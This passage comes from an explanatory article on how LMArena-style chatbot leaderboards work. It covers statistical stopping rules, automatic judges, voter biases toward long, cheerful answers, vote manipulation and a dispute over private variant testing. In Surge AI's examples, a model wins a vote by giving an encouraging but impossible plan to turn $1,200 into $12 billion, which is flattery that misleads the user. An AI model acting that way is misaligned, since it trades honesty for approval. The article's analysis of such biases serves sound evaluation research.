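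If the variants are exactly equal, the test may never stop, so a team needs a spending limit. The chance that either gambler reaches $20 by luck can also be as high as 10% when the variants are equal. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues raise the target to $40 to bring that maximum back to 5%.

### Choosing the prompts as well

Votes on some prompts provide more evidence than votes on others. If almost everyone prefers B's answer to a hard programming question, but people are split over a film recommendation, evidence accumulates faster from votes on programming questions. But a test with only programming questions would measure which model people prefer for programming, which isn't what the team wanted to know.

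Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore draw revealing prompts more often and adjust the gamblers' money to compensate. If the test draws a prompt twice as often as its proper share, it halves both gamblers' money before settling the bet, and if it draws a prompt half as often as its share, it doubles their money. These corrections keep the game fair over the original mix of prompts. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash in the main experiments, predicts which prompts people will feel strongly about. Only people vote, so bad predictions can waste votes but can't break the 5% guarantee.

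The researchers tested prompt selection by replaying stored votes from three collections: 140,000 from LMArena, 16,000 from a Chatbot Arena dataset called PPE, and 63,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The version guided by Gemini needed fewer votes than one that drew prompts at random in 57% of trials on both LMArena and PPE, and in 59% on UltraFeedback. That advantage is small, and the LMArena result could easily be chance because its standard error was 7 points. Two older selection methods did worse than random prompts on all three collections. One of them selects prompts on which voters are most divided, which is close to the opposite of what the betting test needs.

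The test picked the right winner 92% of the time on LMArena, 86% on PPE and 97% on UltraFeedback. The PPE figure is lower because every pair had fewer than 100 votes, which is too few for any method to separate closely matched models.

### Sorting a whole list

To produce a complete ranking, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use the betting test to decide each comparison in an ordinary sorting procedure, the kind computers use to alphabetize names. Sorting saves comparisons because if A beats B and B beats C, there is no need to compare A with C. The 46 models in their LMArena ranking form 1,035 pairs. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, compares at most 213 of them, and quicksort, which repeatedly splits the list around one model, compares about 230 on average.

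The error limit can also vary by pair. Pairs that seem likely to need many votes get a looser limit, especially near-ties, where putting the wrong model first does little harm. On LMArena, this cut the share of available votes that quicksort used from 15.0% to 9.7%.

The table shows quicksort with these limits. Agreement is the share of a pair's votes that went to the higher-ranked model, averaged over pairs, so a random order scores 50%.

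| Collection | Models ranked | Votes used | Agreement | Agreement of Bradley-Terry with all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The merge sort version used 7.6% to 21.7% of the votes and agreed slightly less well. An earlier method, which tracks each model's win rate and stops when the intervals no longer overlap, used 52% to 73% of the votes and produced worse rankings.

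These are good results, but the headline range of 7 to 22% makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The lowest figure comes from UltraFeedback, which Chiang and colleagues class as a synthetic approximation of human preferences, so it doesn't show that the method needs fewer human votes. On LMArena, quicksort scored 61.0%, compared with 62.6% for the full data. Because random order scores 50%, quicksort lost about an eighth of the improvement that the full data provides. The percentages also depend on how many votes had been collected. If LMArena had released twice as many votes on the same models, the same stopping rule would have used a smaller share of them.

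The guarantee assumes that people's preferences on each prompt don't change during the test, that votes are independent of each other once the prompt is known, and that the mix of prompts is fixed in advance. Preferences can also be circular (people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), in which case the final order depends partly on which pairs the sorting procedure happened to compare.

Arena could use the stopping rule, but it can't choose prompts, because its visitors write them. Sorting also ranks models without measuring the gaps between them. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because they want to find the better model, not estimate its win rate. The full method suits a developer that has a panel, a fixed set of prompts and several variants to rank.

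### Adding automatic votes to human ones

An automatic judge can compare answers far more cheaply than a person, but it makes mistakes, and more automatic votes repeat the same mistakes. Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, describe a way to use a large number of automatic labels and a small number of human ones together. Angelopoulos was one of the authors. Statisticians call estimates of this kind prediction-powered. In the simplest version,

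estimate = automatic win rate on all prompts + (human win rate − automatic win rate on the prompts that people also judged)

Suppose an automatic judge compares two variants on 20,000 prompts and picks the new one 57% of the time. People judge a random 1,000 of those prompts and pick the new variant 52% of the time, while the automatic judge picked it 55% of the time on the same 1,000. The automatic judge overrates the new variant by three percentage points, and subtracting those from 57% gives an estimate of 54%. The human votes alone also gave a fair estimate, 52%, but the automatic votes on the other 19,000 prompts show that the 1,000 happened to be a little unfavourable to the new variant.

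Refined versions multiply the automatic part by a weight, which falls towards zero if the judge is useless. With the best weight and plenty of automatic votes, the fraction of human votes saved equals the square of the correlation between the human and automatic votes. For two closely matched variants, a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time has a correlation of 0.5 with them, which saves 25% of the human votes. Agreement of 80% saves 36%, and 90% saves 64%.

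Generating answers for the automatic judge also costs money. For the 5-point gap, a team with a judge at 80% agreement might add 200,000 automatic comparisons and save about 12,000 of its 38,000 human votes. At the 6 cents per battle assumed earlier, the answers alone would cost $12,000. The votes saved would be worth only $6,000 at 50 cents each but $48,000 at $4 each, so the method saves money only when human votes are expensive relative to generated answers.

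The correction also works only if the prompts that people vote on are a random sample of the whole set. If the team sends people only the prompts that look difficult, the correction will be right for difficult prompts and wrong for the rest. The team must not train the judge on the same human votes that it later uses for the correction, because the judge would look more accurate than it is.

Arena has offered a related shortcut, AutoEval, since July 2026. Arena trained a model on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. It uses these predictions in place of human votes on a new model's answers and combines them with people's votes on the other models to produce a provisional score in under an hour. Unlike a prediction-powered estimate, the score includes no human votes on the new model, so any errors in predicting how people will respond to that model's style go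 uncorrected. Arena replaces the score once enough people have voted on the new model.

In a test on more than 40 models released after the predictor's training data ended, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 apart. Within 5 points, neither AutoEval nor live votes could separate the models. Arena suggests using the scores to draw up a shortlist. A team with ten variants could drop the ones that trail by more than 15 points and collect human votes only on the rest.

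## What voters reward and what they miss

Votes are useful to a developer only if people tend to vote for better answers. They generally do, but they also favour long and cheerful answers and overlook many factual errors.

### Voters and experts

In the best-known test of the voters' judgment, Berkeley graduate students acted as experts and judged 160 battles again. Each battle was between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta. Chiang and colleagues found that voters agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases, while the two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%.

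These figures look better than they are, because everyone preferred GPT-4 Turbo most of the time. Two judges who each pick it in 80% of battles, for unrelated reasons, will still agree in 68% of them (both pick it in 64% and both reject it in 4%). The last column of the table gives the equivalent figure for each pair of judges, calculated from their win rates as if nobody had called a tie.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Agreement if unrelated |
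|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

With so few battles, each agreement rate has a margin of error of at least six percentage points, so the differences between rows are rough. Still, a single vote is evidently weak evidence of what a careful expert would have chosen, and many votes together are much better evidence. Voters as a group picked the right model, GPT-4 Turbo, over both Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but somewhat understated its lead. Against Llama 2 13B, voters preferred it 81% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 89% and 87% of the time.

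Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts with no right answer, where a reasonable person could prefer either response. They report that voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and they attribute most of that gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. That is plausible, since the experts used a search engine and most voters presumably don't. More votes would solve the problem if voters missed errors at random, but a model whose errors are hard to notice will still gain votes from people who don't check.

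### Picking the correct answer

The models in that test are now very old. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 votes that LMArena collected on 53 newer models between April and July 2025. They selected 2,773 mathematics prompts with a definite answer and had two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark the responses. They kept only the 2,143 battles on which the two agreed.

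In 23% of these battles, or about 490, one answer was correct and the other was wrong. Voters picked the correct one 74% of the time. The remaining 26% presumably includes some ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. Voters' mistakes tended to involve complex formulas and exact calculations, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots. The study left out questions on which the two markers disagreed, and they probably disagreed most often about the hardest ones, so the figure for all mathematics questions may be lower than 74%.

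Both answers were correct in another 67% of the battles, and voters still named a winner in 56% of those. This can be reasonable, since one correct explanation can be clearer than another. Voters called a tie or "both are bad" in the other 44%, compared with 27.5% in the whole dataset, so many of them apparently noticed that the answers were similar in quality. Half of the winning answers were concise and nearly half added context beyond the minimum, so the voters who chose a winner didn't all prefer the same kind of explanation.

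Few questions on Arena have a single numerical answer, but most answers contain checkable facts. In July 2026 Arena published an audit of more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 battles. An AI system split each answer into separate claims, and search agents estimated the probability that each was true. On the text board, the average answer made five claims, and 87% of all claims were true. If errors occurred independently, about half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one.

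Arena then scored models on factuality alone, treating the answer with the higher average truthfulness as the winner of each battle. Those scores had only a weak positive correlation with the scores from votes. When Arena gave factuality more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. According to Arena, OpenAI was the only company whose flagship models had steadily become more factual, although nearly every company's models had become more popular with voters.

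The weak correlation doesn't prove that voters ignore errors. On factuality, a model that makes one safe claim per answer will beat one that makes ten useful claims and a small error, though most people would prefer the second answer. An answer with no checkable claims does at least as well as its rival. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena describes its own fact-checking as very pedantic. It therefore offers a combined ranking in which factuality counts for 25%, but visitors have to switch it on, and the default ranking depends on votes alone.

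### Length and formatting

Length is the biggest known influence on votes apart from the models themselves. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (Li et al., 2024), which introduced style control, gives length a regression weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. On the usual scale for such weights, one unit is a typical difference between two answers (one standard deviation). A typical advantage in length would then raise an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, a gain of 43 points. A typical advantage in lists would add about 5 points.

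When Li and colleagues left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so if a study measures only lists, their weight will include much of the effect of length.

The next table shows how some models moved in August 2024 when the platform removed each effect. Models could share a place.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
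|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Many users found it hard to believe that two small, cheap models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had been sharing sixth place with much larger ones. Claude 3 Opus, by contrast, seems to have lost votes mainly because of its plain formatting. It rose eight places when the platform controlled for formatting, but only two when it controlled for length. The leader stayed first in every version of the ranking, so style explains only part of the order. These shifts may also overstate the effect of style, since a longer answer may be a better one.

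Some people doubt that rankings should correct for style at all. According to Manning's textbook on training models from human feedback, style is part of what makes information valuable, since a retelling of familiar facts can become a bestseller. On this view, a model that is more fun to use is a better product. Arena agrees that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, because a chatbot has to communicate well, and worries only that good presentation will hide errors. How much style matters to a developer depends on the product, since charm helps a companion app but not a program that extracts figures from invoices.

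Voters may also prefer an answer that arrives sooner, so Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes an adjustment for loading time as well as for length and formatting. Differences in speed could affect the votes when a developer compares two variants on different servers.

### Tone

By the spring of 2025, answers on the platform had become more emotional. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression to cover tone and emojis. An AI model sorted answers into five classes, from very negative (dismissive or sarcastic) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic and encouraging). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative.

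Very negative answers won 65% of their battles against merely negative ones. LMArena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed when it does so half-heartedly.

The raw win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because a cheerful answer may also be longer or come from a stronger model. The full regression accounts for both, and its largest weight for any tone was 0.043 (against negative answers), compared with 0.238 for length. The adjustment still moved some models noticeably. Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7, which wrote more soberly, rose.

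Emojis had a weight of −0.004 in the regression, which also measured tone, so they added almost nothing to the effect of the cheerful tone they usually come with. This is only limited evidence against the common complaint that models climb the ranking by decorating their answers.

### Confident and agreeable answers

Style and quality often go together, but an experiment can separate them. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare AI-written answers with deliberate flaws, so the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

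The judges may have noticed the factual errors and minded them less, or they may have missed them. Wu and Aji then had judges assess several qualities separately, including accuracy, and calculated a rating for each. The AI judges became considerably better at assessing factual accuracy, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. It therefore seems more likely that the crowd workers missed the errors, because they could have reported any they had seen when asked about accuracy. If so, a clearer question or an extra button on Arena wouldn't help much. Voters would need time or tools to check the facts.

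Surge AI, which sells human evaluation to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer pointed out the difference. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at equal depth the round pan holds little more than half as much batter.

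In another of Surge AI's examples, a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. One model called this a thrilling challenge and gave a detailed plan with a growth table that ended at $12 billion. The other answered that this was impossible because it would require a ten-million-fold return. The user voted for the plan. People may well have voted for answers like these because they were encouraging, but two or three cases can't show how often this happens.

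The 52% is hard to interpret. In its account of the audit, Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it handled ties. Its headline calls 52% of the votes wrong, but two careful people will disagree about half the time when the answers are equally good, and more often if a tie counts as a third verdict. In battles where one model was clearly stronger, the Berkeley students disagreed with voters only 17% to 27% of the time. Surge AI also has a commercial reason to discredit free votes. In 2026 it launched a rival leaderboard, Antidote, in which paid experts judge answers to questions from their own work and may spend hours on one response.

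Even so, Jung and colleagues' mathematics results support the complaint's main point that a sizeable minority of votes go to wrong answers. There is no such evidence for its claim that voters spend two seconds on a decision.

The platform has responded to this criticism mainly by publishing data and adding corrections. In April 2025, after complaints about the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, it released more than 2,000 of that model's battles so that people could read the answers and judge the votes, as Willison reported. The factuality ranking goes further by checking for errors directly instead of using style as a warning sign, but it still counts the votes that rewarded those errors, combining them with a second set of results.

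### Who votes and what they ask

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out the latest models. Arena now has a broader public, but its users are still self-selected. Surge AI argues that most people come for free access to expensive models and vote only to get it. That may make them less careful, but it also means some ask questions they actually want answered.

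Prompts in the early data were short, averaging 95 tokens, or about 70 English words. In Jung and colleagues' 2025 data, about 30% of prompts concerned software or AI. Chiang and colleagues had earlier stressed how varied the questions were, sorting them into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the questions. Both descriptions can be true, because many small topics may belong to the same few professions.

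Arena's conversations have changed since then. English fell from 77% of conversations in January 2024 to just over half in the mid-2025 data that LMArena (2025) released. "Hard" prompts, which have to meet several criteria, rose from about 20% of a million prompts in LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) to about a third. Some of that rise may come from labelling, because the platform had switched to a different AI model to sort prompts.

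Harder prompts separate models better, while a leaderboard full of easy questions makes good and mediocre models look alike. In an early test with an AI judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but on only 53% of requests for film recommendations. Each figure rests on just 30 prompts, but the difference is large.

Some prompts provide almost no information. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 that consisted only of a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies are usually much the same, yet users named a winner 79% of the time, more often than in the dataset as a whole. Perhaps a person who types "hi" just wants to see the models' names and clicks any button.

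Some voters reuse well-known test questions. Dunlap, Lu and colleagues, in *How Many User Prompts are New?*, analysed 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts were clearly different from anything submitted on an earlier day. Fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in popular benchmarks, and 2.1% were greetings. Questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry" surged when a new model came out, and users often put the same question to several pairs of models in a row. If the platform didn't filter out repeated prompts, a developer could gain votes by training its model to count the r's in "strawberry".

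Votes also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. In the 2025 data, about 30% of votes came after the first one in a session, when two new models had to continue from the answer the user had just preferred. Gemini models did worse in these later votes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash was smaller when the earlier answer had come from another Gemini model. The first vote of a session is the better guide for a product in which one model handles the whole conversation, because that model doesn't have to continue from another model's answer.

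On questions of value, the result can depend on who votes. Jung and colleagues identified 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes. Most answers presented several viewpoints, and only 6% took a side. In the 81 decided battles that included an answer that took a side, that answer won 54% of the time. The margin of error easily includes 50%, so these voters showed no clear preference for balance or partisanship. The researchers worry that a change in the mix of voters could move models up or down on such questions without any change in quality. Their sample is too small to show that this happens, but Khalaf and colleagues split votes by language and found that the best model overall can serve some groups noticeably worse.

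### Expert and category boards

Arena's category boards let a developer compare models mostly on questions like its own. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* assigns every prompt to one of 23 fields of work and ranks models separately in eight of the largest. It also describes the expert board, which covers prompts that seem to come from people at the forefront of their field.

The choice of board can reverse the order of two models. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, based on data from 1 December 2025, Grok 4.1 was 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts, which is practically a tie. On expert prompts, Opus was 105 points ahead and would be expected to win about 65% of battles with a winner. Expert scores are less precise than general ones, but even a margin of ±26 on each would put a margin of only ±37 on the 105-point gap. Models that reason at length before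 answering tended to do better on the expert board, with exceptions such as Opus 4.5, which scored higher there without the extra reasoning.

Jung and colleagues found similar reversals in narrower categories. None of the eight Claude models in their data ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. An AI model that examined the votes attributed those wins to correctness and precision. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model that ranked 19th overall, came first in mathematics with 138 wins and 30 losses. It also ranked fourth for accuracy, so voters seem to have rewarded accuracy in this case.

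Arena chooses the questions for its expert board by the expertise shown in the prompt, but doesn't select voters for competence. The person who wrote the prompt votes as on any other board. Someone who can phrase a difficult legal question probably understands the answer better than a random visitor would, but may still not check the citations. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, instead takes its users' professions from the job titles on their résumés. This identifies lawyers more reliably but doesn't ensure that they read the answers carefully.

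A developer can also choose how much each category counts toward the ranking. Jung and colleagues built a tool for this and tried it with ten people who develop or evaluate AI models or have similar academic experience. A team making a tutoring app, for example, could drop the programming questions and give more weight to explanations for teenagers. The resulting ranking would fit the product better but have wider margins of error.

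### Careless and hostile votes

Random clicks shrink the gaps between models without favouring any of them, but other careless votes do more damage. A person who always clicks on the longer answer favours wordy models, and more votes from similar people won't correct that. Style control can remove some of this effect because the preference is consistent.

Hostile voters want a particular model to win or lose. Jung and colleagues cite three studies that found arenas vulnerable to such manipulation. By a rough calculation, 58 extra votes for a model that has won half of its 4,000 decided votes would raise its score by about 5 points, enough to pass several rivals in the crowded part of the table. The attacker has to wait for the model to appear and recognise it despite its hidden name. If about 90 models share the battles equally, each one takes part in roughly one battle in 45, so casting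 58 votes for it would take about 2,600 battles.

Most of the platform's defences are meant to make those 2,600 battles difficult. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) lists a daily limit on votes from each internet address, protection against automated traffic, and a Google bot test that runs with every chat and vote. It also lists the statistical check for unusual voters and a delay before publication so that staff can investigate anything suspicious. At the time, LMArena was considering optional user accounts.

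These measures work best against one person or program voting many times. They are weaker against a large group of real people who each vote a few times for a model they like, because each of them looks like an ordinary user. It is also hard to call such votes cheating, since an enthusiast who recognises a favourite model may sincerely prefer its answers, and nobody can tell from the vote whether it reflects loyalty or judgement. The best protection is a large number of votes on the model itself. With 64,000 decided votes, the same 5-point gain would take more than 900 false ones. More votes on other models don't help.

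## Testing many variants in private and publishing the best

If a developer tests ten variants in private and releases the one with the highest score, that score will usually be too high, even when every voter is honest and careful. The released variant will also usually be better than one picked at random, so only part of the gain in score is an error. In April 2025, a dispute over the size of these effects led the platform to change several of its rules.

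### What happens under a codename

Arena lets any developer enter a model that is not yet publicly available. Each variant stays in battles under its own codename until its score settles or the developer withdraws it. Arena then privately sends the developer the result, shares conversations that may help improve the model, and removes the variant from the site. In 2025, LMArena offered developers samples of up to 20% of the votes.

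The public sees a score only if the developer releases the model. Once Arena starts testing a released model, the developer can't pause or stop the test, and Arena publishes the score however bad it is. A developer that wants the option of keeping a poor score private therefore has to test before release.

### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,500. The standard error of a measured score after n decided votes between evenly matched models is 347/√n, which is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. The highest of ten such scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the developer's top-scoring variant will score about 1,517 after 1,000 votes and about 1,510 after 3,000.

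Statisticians call this selection bias. Each of the ten scores is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest is too low only if all ten are, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. A 95% confidence interval normally lies entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time, but the interval for the best of ten equally good variants does so 22% of the time.

The error grows slowly with the number of variants. It averages 0.56 standard errors for two equal variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Votes cast after the choice don't have this bias, so they pull the score back towards 1,500. Pooling 1,000 private votes with 3,000 later ones reduces the expected error from 17 points to about 4, and using only the later votes removes the bias.

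Real variants are rarely equal, so the votes also help the developer find a better one. The next table separates the two effects for ten variants. The spread is the standard deviation of their true scores, so about two-thirds of variants lie within that distance of the average.

| Spread of true scores | Votes per variant | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real lead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
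| 0 | 1,000 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 32 | 29 | 3 |

The more the variants differ, the less luck decides which one wins. With a spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, 29 points of the winner's 32-point lead reflect a preference that voters will still have after its release. The other 3 points are luck and will disappear as new votes come in.

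### What the audit found

The dispute began with the audit by Singh and colleagues, which drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The platform leaves private variants out of the data it releases, so the researchers had to find them on the site. Between January and March 2025 they used a script to run 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They then asked a simple question, such as the capital of England, so that both models would give the same answer, and voted for a tie. Because the platform discards such battles, this should hardly have affected the rankings.

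Before Meta released its Llama 4 models, the researchers found 27 private variants on the main leaderboard whose responses identified them as Meta's. Google had ten and Amazon seven. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs, and they couldn't identify the makers of 14 others.

Asking a model who made it can produce a wrong answer. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and four of the 27 Meta identifications rest on only one or two replies. Others have much stronger support, such as the variant codenamed "kronus", which named Meta 73 times. The count is probably about right, though it may be too low for companies that had no major release that winter.

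The audit had no access to the variants' private scores, so it shows that Meta had many variants to choose from, but not that Meta released the highest scorer or how many points it gained. The conference version leaves out the companies' names and reports only that one provider tested 27 variants before publishing a model that took second place.

To estimate the possible gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest measured score as the number of variants grew. The second version of their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix.

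A gain of 50 points from testing 20 variants is far more believable than a gain of 100 points from testing ten. For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above their average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. The best and worst would then typically be 200 points apart, and the best would win 76% of its battles against the worst. Final candidates for the same release are unlikely to differ that much. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants needs a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is still large but possible.

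### Two tests on the live site

In March 2025 the researchers also entered their own models. They submitted the same version of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can read images, under two codenames without telling the platform. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Public models in between |
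|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1,052 (±21/22) | 1,069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, two versions | 1,059 (±18/23) | 1,097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is due to chance, since the margins of error on the two scores combine to about ±30 points. It shows that when each copy has only about a thousand votes, chance alone can move a model past four others in the order of scores.

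The 38-point gap between the two different versions is slightly larger than its combined margin of about ±34, so one version was probably better, although the two intervals overlap. The true difference may well be smaller than 38 points. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the highest and lowest the models obtained, which suggests that they chose a large gap to illustrate the point.

### The platform's reply

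The platform first answered on social media that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which stops developers from simply reporting their highest test result. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that this answer did not address the main complaint. A developer can still look at all its private scores and release the highest-scoring variant without breaking that rule.

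In a longer reply, Arena answered the complaint by pointing out that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the test gives no evidence that the same model can receive substantially different scores. This is correct, but a reader who looked only at the order of scores would still have seen one copy four places above the other.

Arena also rejected the simulation because the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants' scores, which determined the size of the gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, adds that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve without simulating any votes. The revised paper describes simulated battles and fitted Bradley-Terry scores, but the spread is still an assumption. Arena ran its own simulation of identical variants, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

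The two sides hardly disagree on this narrower question. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. Their approximation somewhat overestimates the gain for so few variants, and a more exact calculation gives about 14 points. For 27 identical variants, the gain would be about 13. All these gains are far below 100 points, but they aren't negligible in a crowded part of the leaderboard.

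The appendix also gives a gain of about 56 points for 50 variants whose true scores have a spread of 20, and it calls the whole gain bias. By the method in the table above, the gain would be about 47 points, of which 43 would come from choosing a better variant. The platform makes the same distinction in its note. It argues that only the error from limited votes is bias, and that choosing a better variant isn't a problem because a benchmark should help people find the best model.

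That argument holds for readers who want to know which released model voters prefer, but it is weaker for those who use the leaderboard to compare companies. In another of the audit's simulations, a family of models that was weaker on average ranked above a stronger one because its developer could choose the best of several variants, while the other developer entered only one. The winning model's score may be almost entirely accurate in such a case, but it reflects the number of variants tried as well as the quality of the work. Willison's proposal to add a footnote to each leading score, giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the unreleased ones, would help here.

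Arena is right that fresh votes soon remove the error that comes from luck, but a score published on launch day still contains all of it, and most news reports will quote that score. If 3,000 private votes stay in the calculation, 3,000 fresh votes only halve the error.

Finally, Arena denied that it had favoured large companies or kept its policy secret. LMSYS had indeed published rules in March 2024 that let developers test unreleased models anonymously, get the results in private and withdraw a model. But Arena also promised to state in future that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. To show that access was open, Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This shows that a smaller company could get access if it asked, but not that academic labs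 knew they could ask. Cohere had never tested a private variant before the audit.

According to The Decoder, the platform says it tries to satisfy all testing requests "within our capacity" and lets developers decide how many variants to test. This policy benefits a company with the staff to prepare 27 variants far more than one that can prepare two.

### Who gets the battles and the data

Singh and colleagues also complained that models from some companies appeared in many more battles than models from others. They found that the highest share of a day's battles reached by any one model was 34% for both OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only 3.4% for the research institute Ai2 and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

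This comparison has a selection bias of its own. Google's figure is the highest among its 18 models, while Reka had only one model in the sample. Each day's sample was also small. OpenAI's peak comes from 34 appearances in 100 battles on 28 February 2025. That was the day after the date in the model's name, and the platform deliberately showed new models more often.

Even so, the platform's stated weights don't seem to explain such high peaks. Under the weights LMArena published in May 2025, one new model among about 40 active ones would appear in roughly 16% of battles. On 31 January, a Google variant codenamed "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles in the sample, or 34%, and another, "goblin", appeared in 36. Different weights may have applied in January, but the researchers had good reason to ask about them.

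Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them. Reweighting can keep this from biasing the scores, but frequently shown models still get narrower intervals and their developers get more data. Private testing adds to the imbalance. With the May 2025 weights, ten variants in testing at once would have had a combined weight of 50, nearly the combined weight of all the public models then active.

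A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the platform sends there. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Over the whole period, the audit estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of Ai2, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. These prompts are valuable because a company can use them to train its next model for the same voters.

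Part of the argument over data was about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put it at 40.9%. The lower figure counted only models under fully open licences and left out open-weight models such as Llama, whose licences carry restrictions. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

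The remaining 61.4% went to proprietary models, but there were also more of them. On average, a proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as a fully open one. This imbalance is much smaller than the factor of 68, which compares four of the largest AI companies with four research institutions that entered few models.

### What changed afterwards

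LMArena revised its policy on 27 May 2025, four weeks after the audit appeared. It now stated explicitly that all developers may test several variants, and it promised to publish a list of retired models from 15 June. From July, it would also release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce it, although it might label models that never reached the leaderboard "anonymous". The company also began to mark scores based on private tests.

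The audit's two main demands went further. Singh and colleagues accepted that private testing has legitimate uses, but they wanted the platform to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena's April 2026 policy contains neither rule. A developer may still withdraw a variant, and it may test as many as the system can handle without disclosing how many it tested.

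If every score were published, a company might stop testing experimental variants because each failure would be public, and it would then learn less from voters before a release. Publishing only the number of variants tested would avoid most of this problem and let readers estimate how much luck inflated the best score. For its own decisions, a developer can avoid this error more simply by choosing the variant with one set of votes and measuring it with another.

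### Rules against near-identical entries

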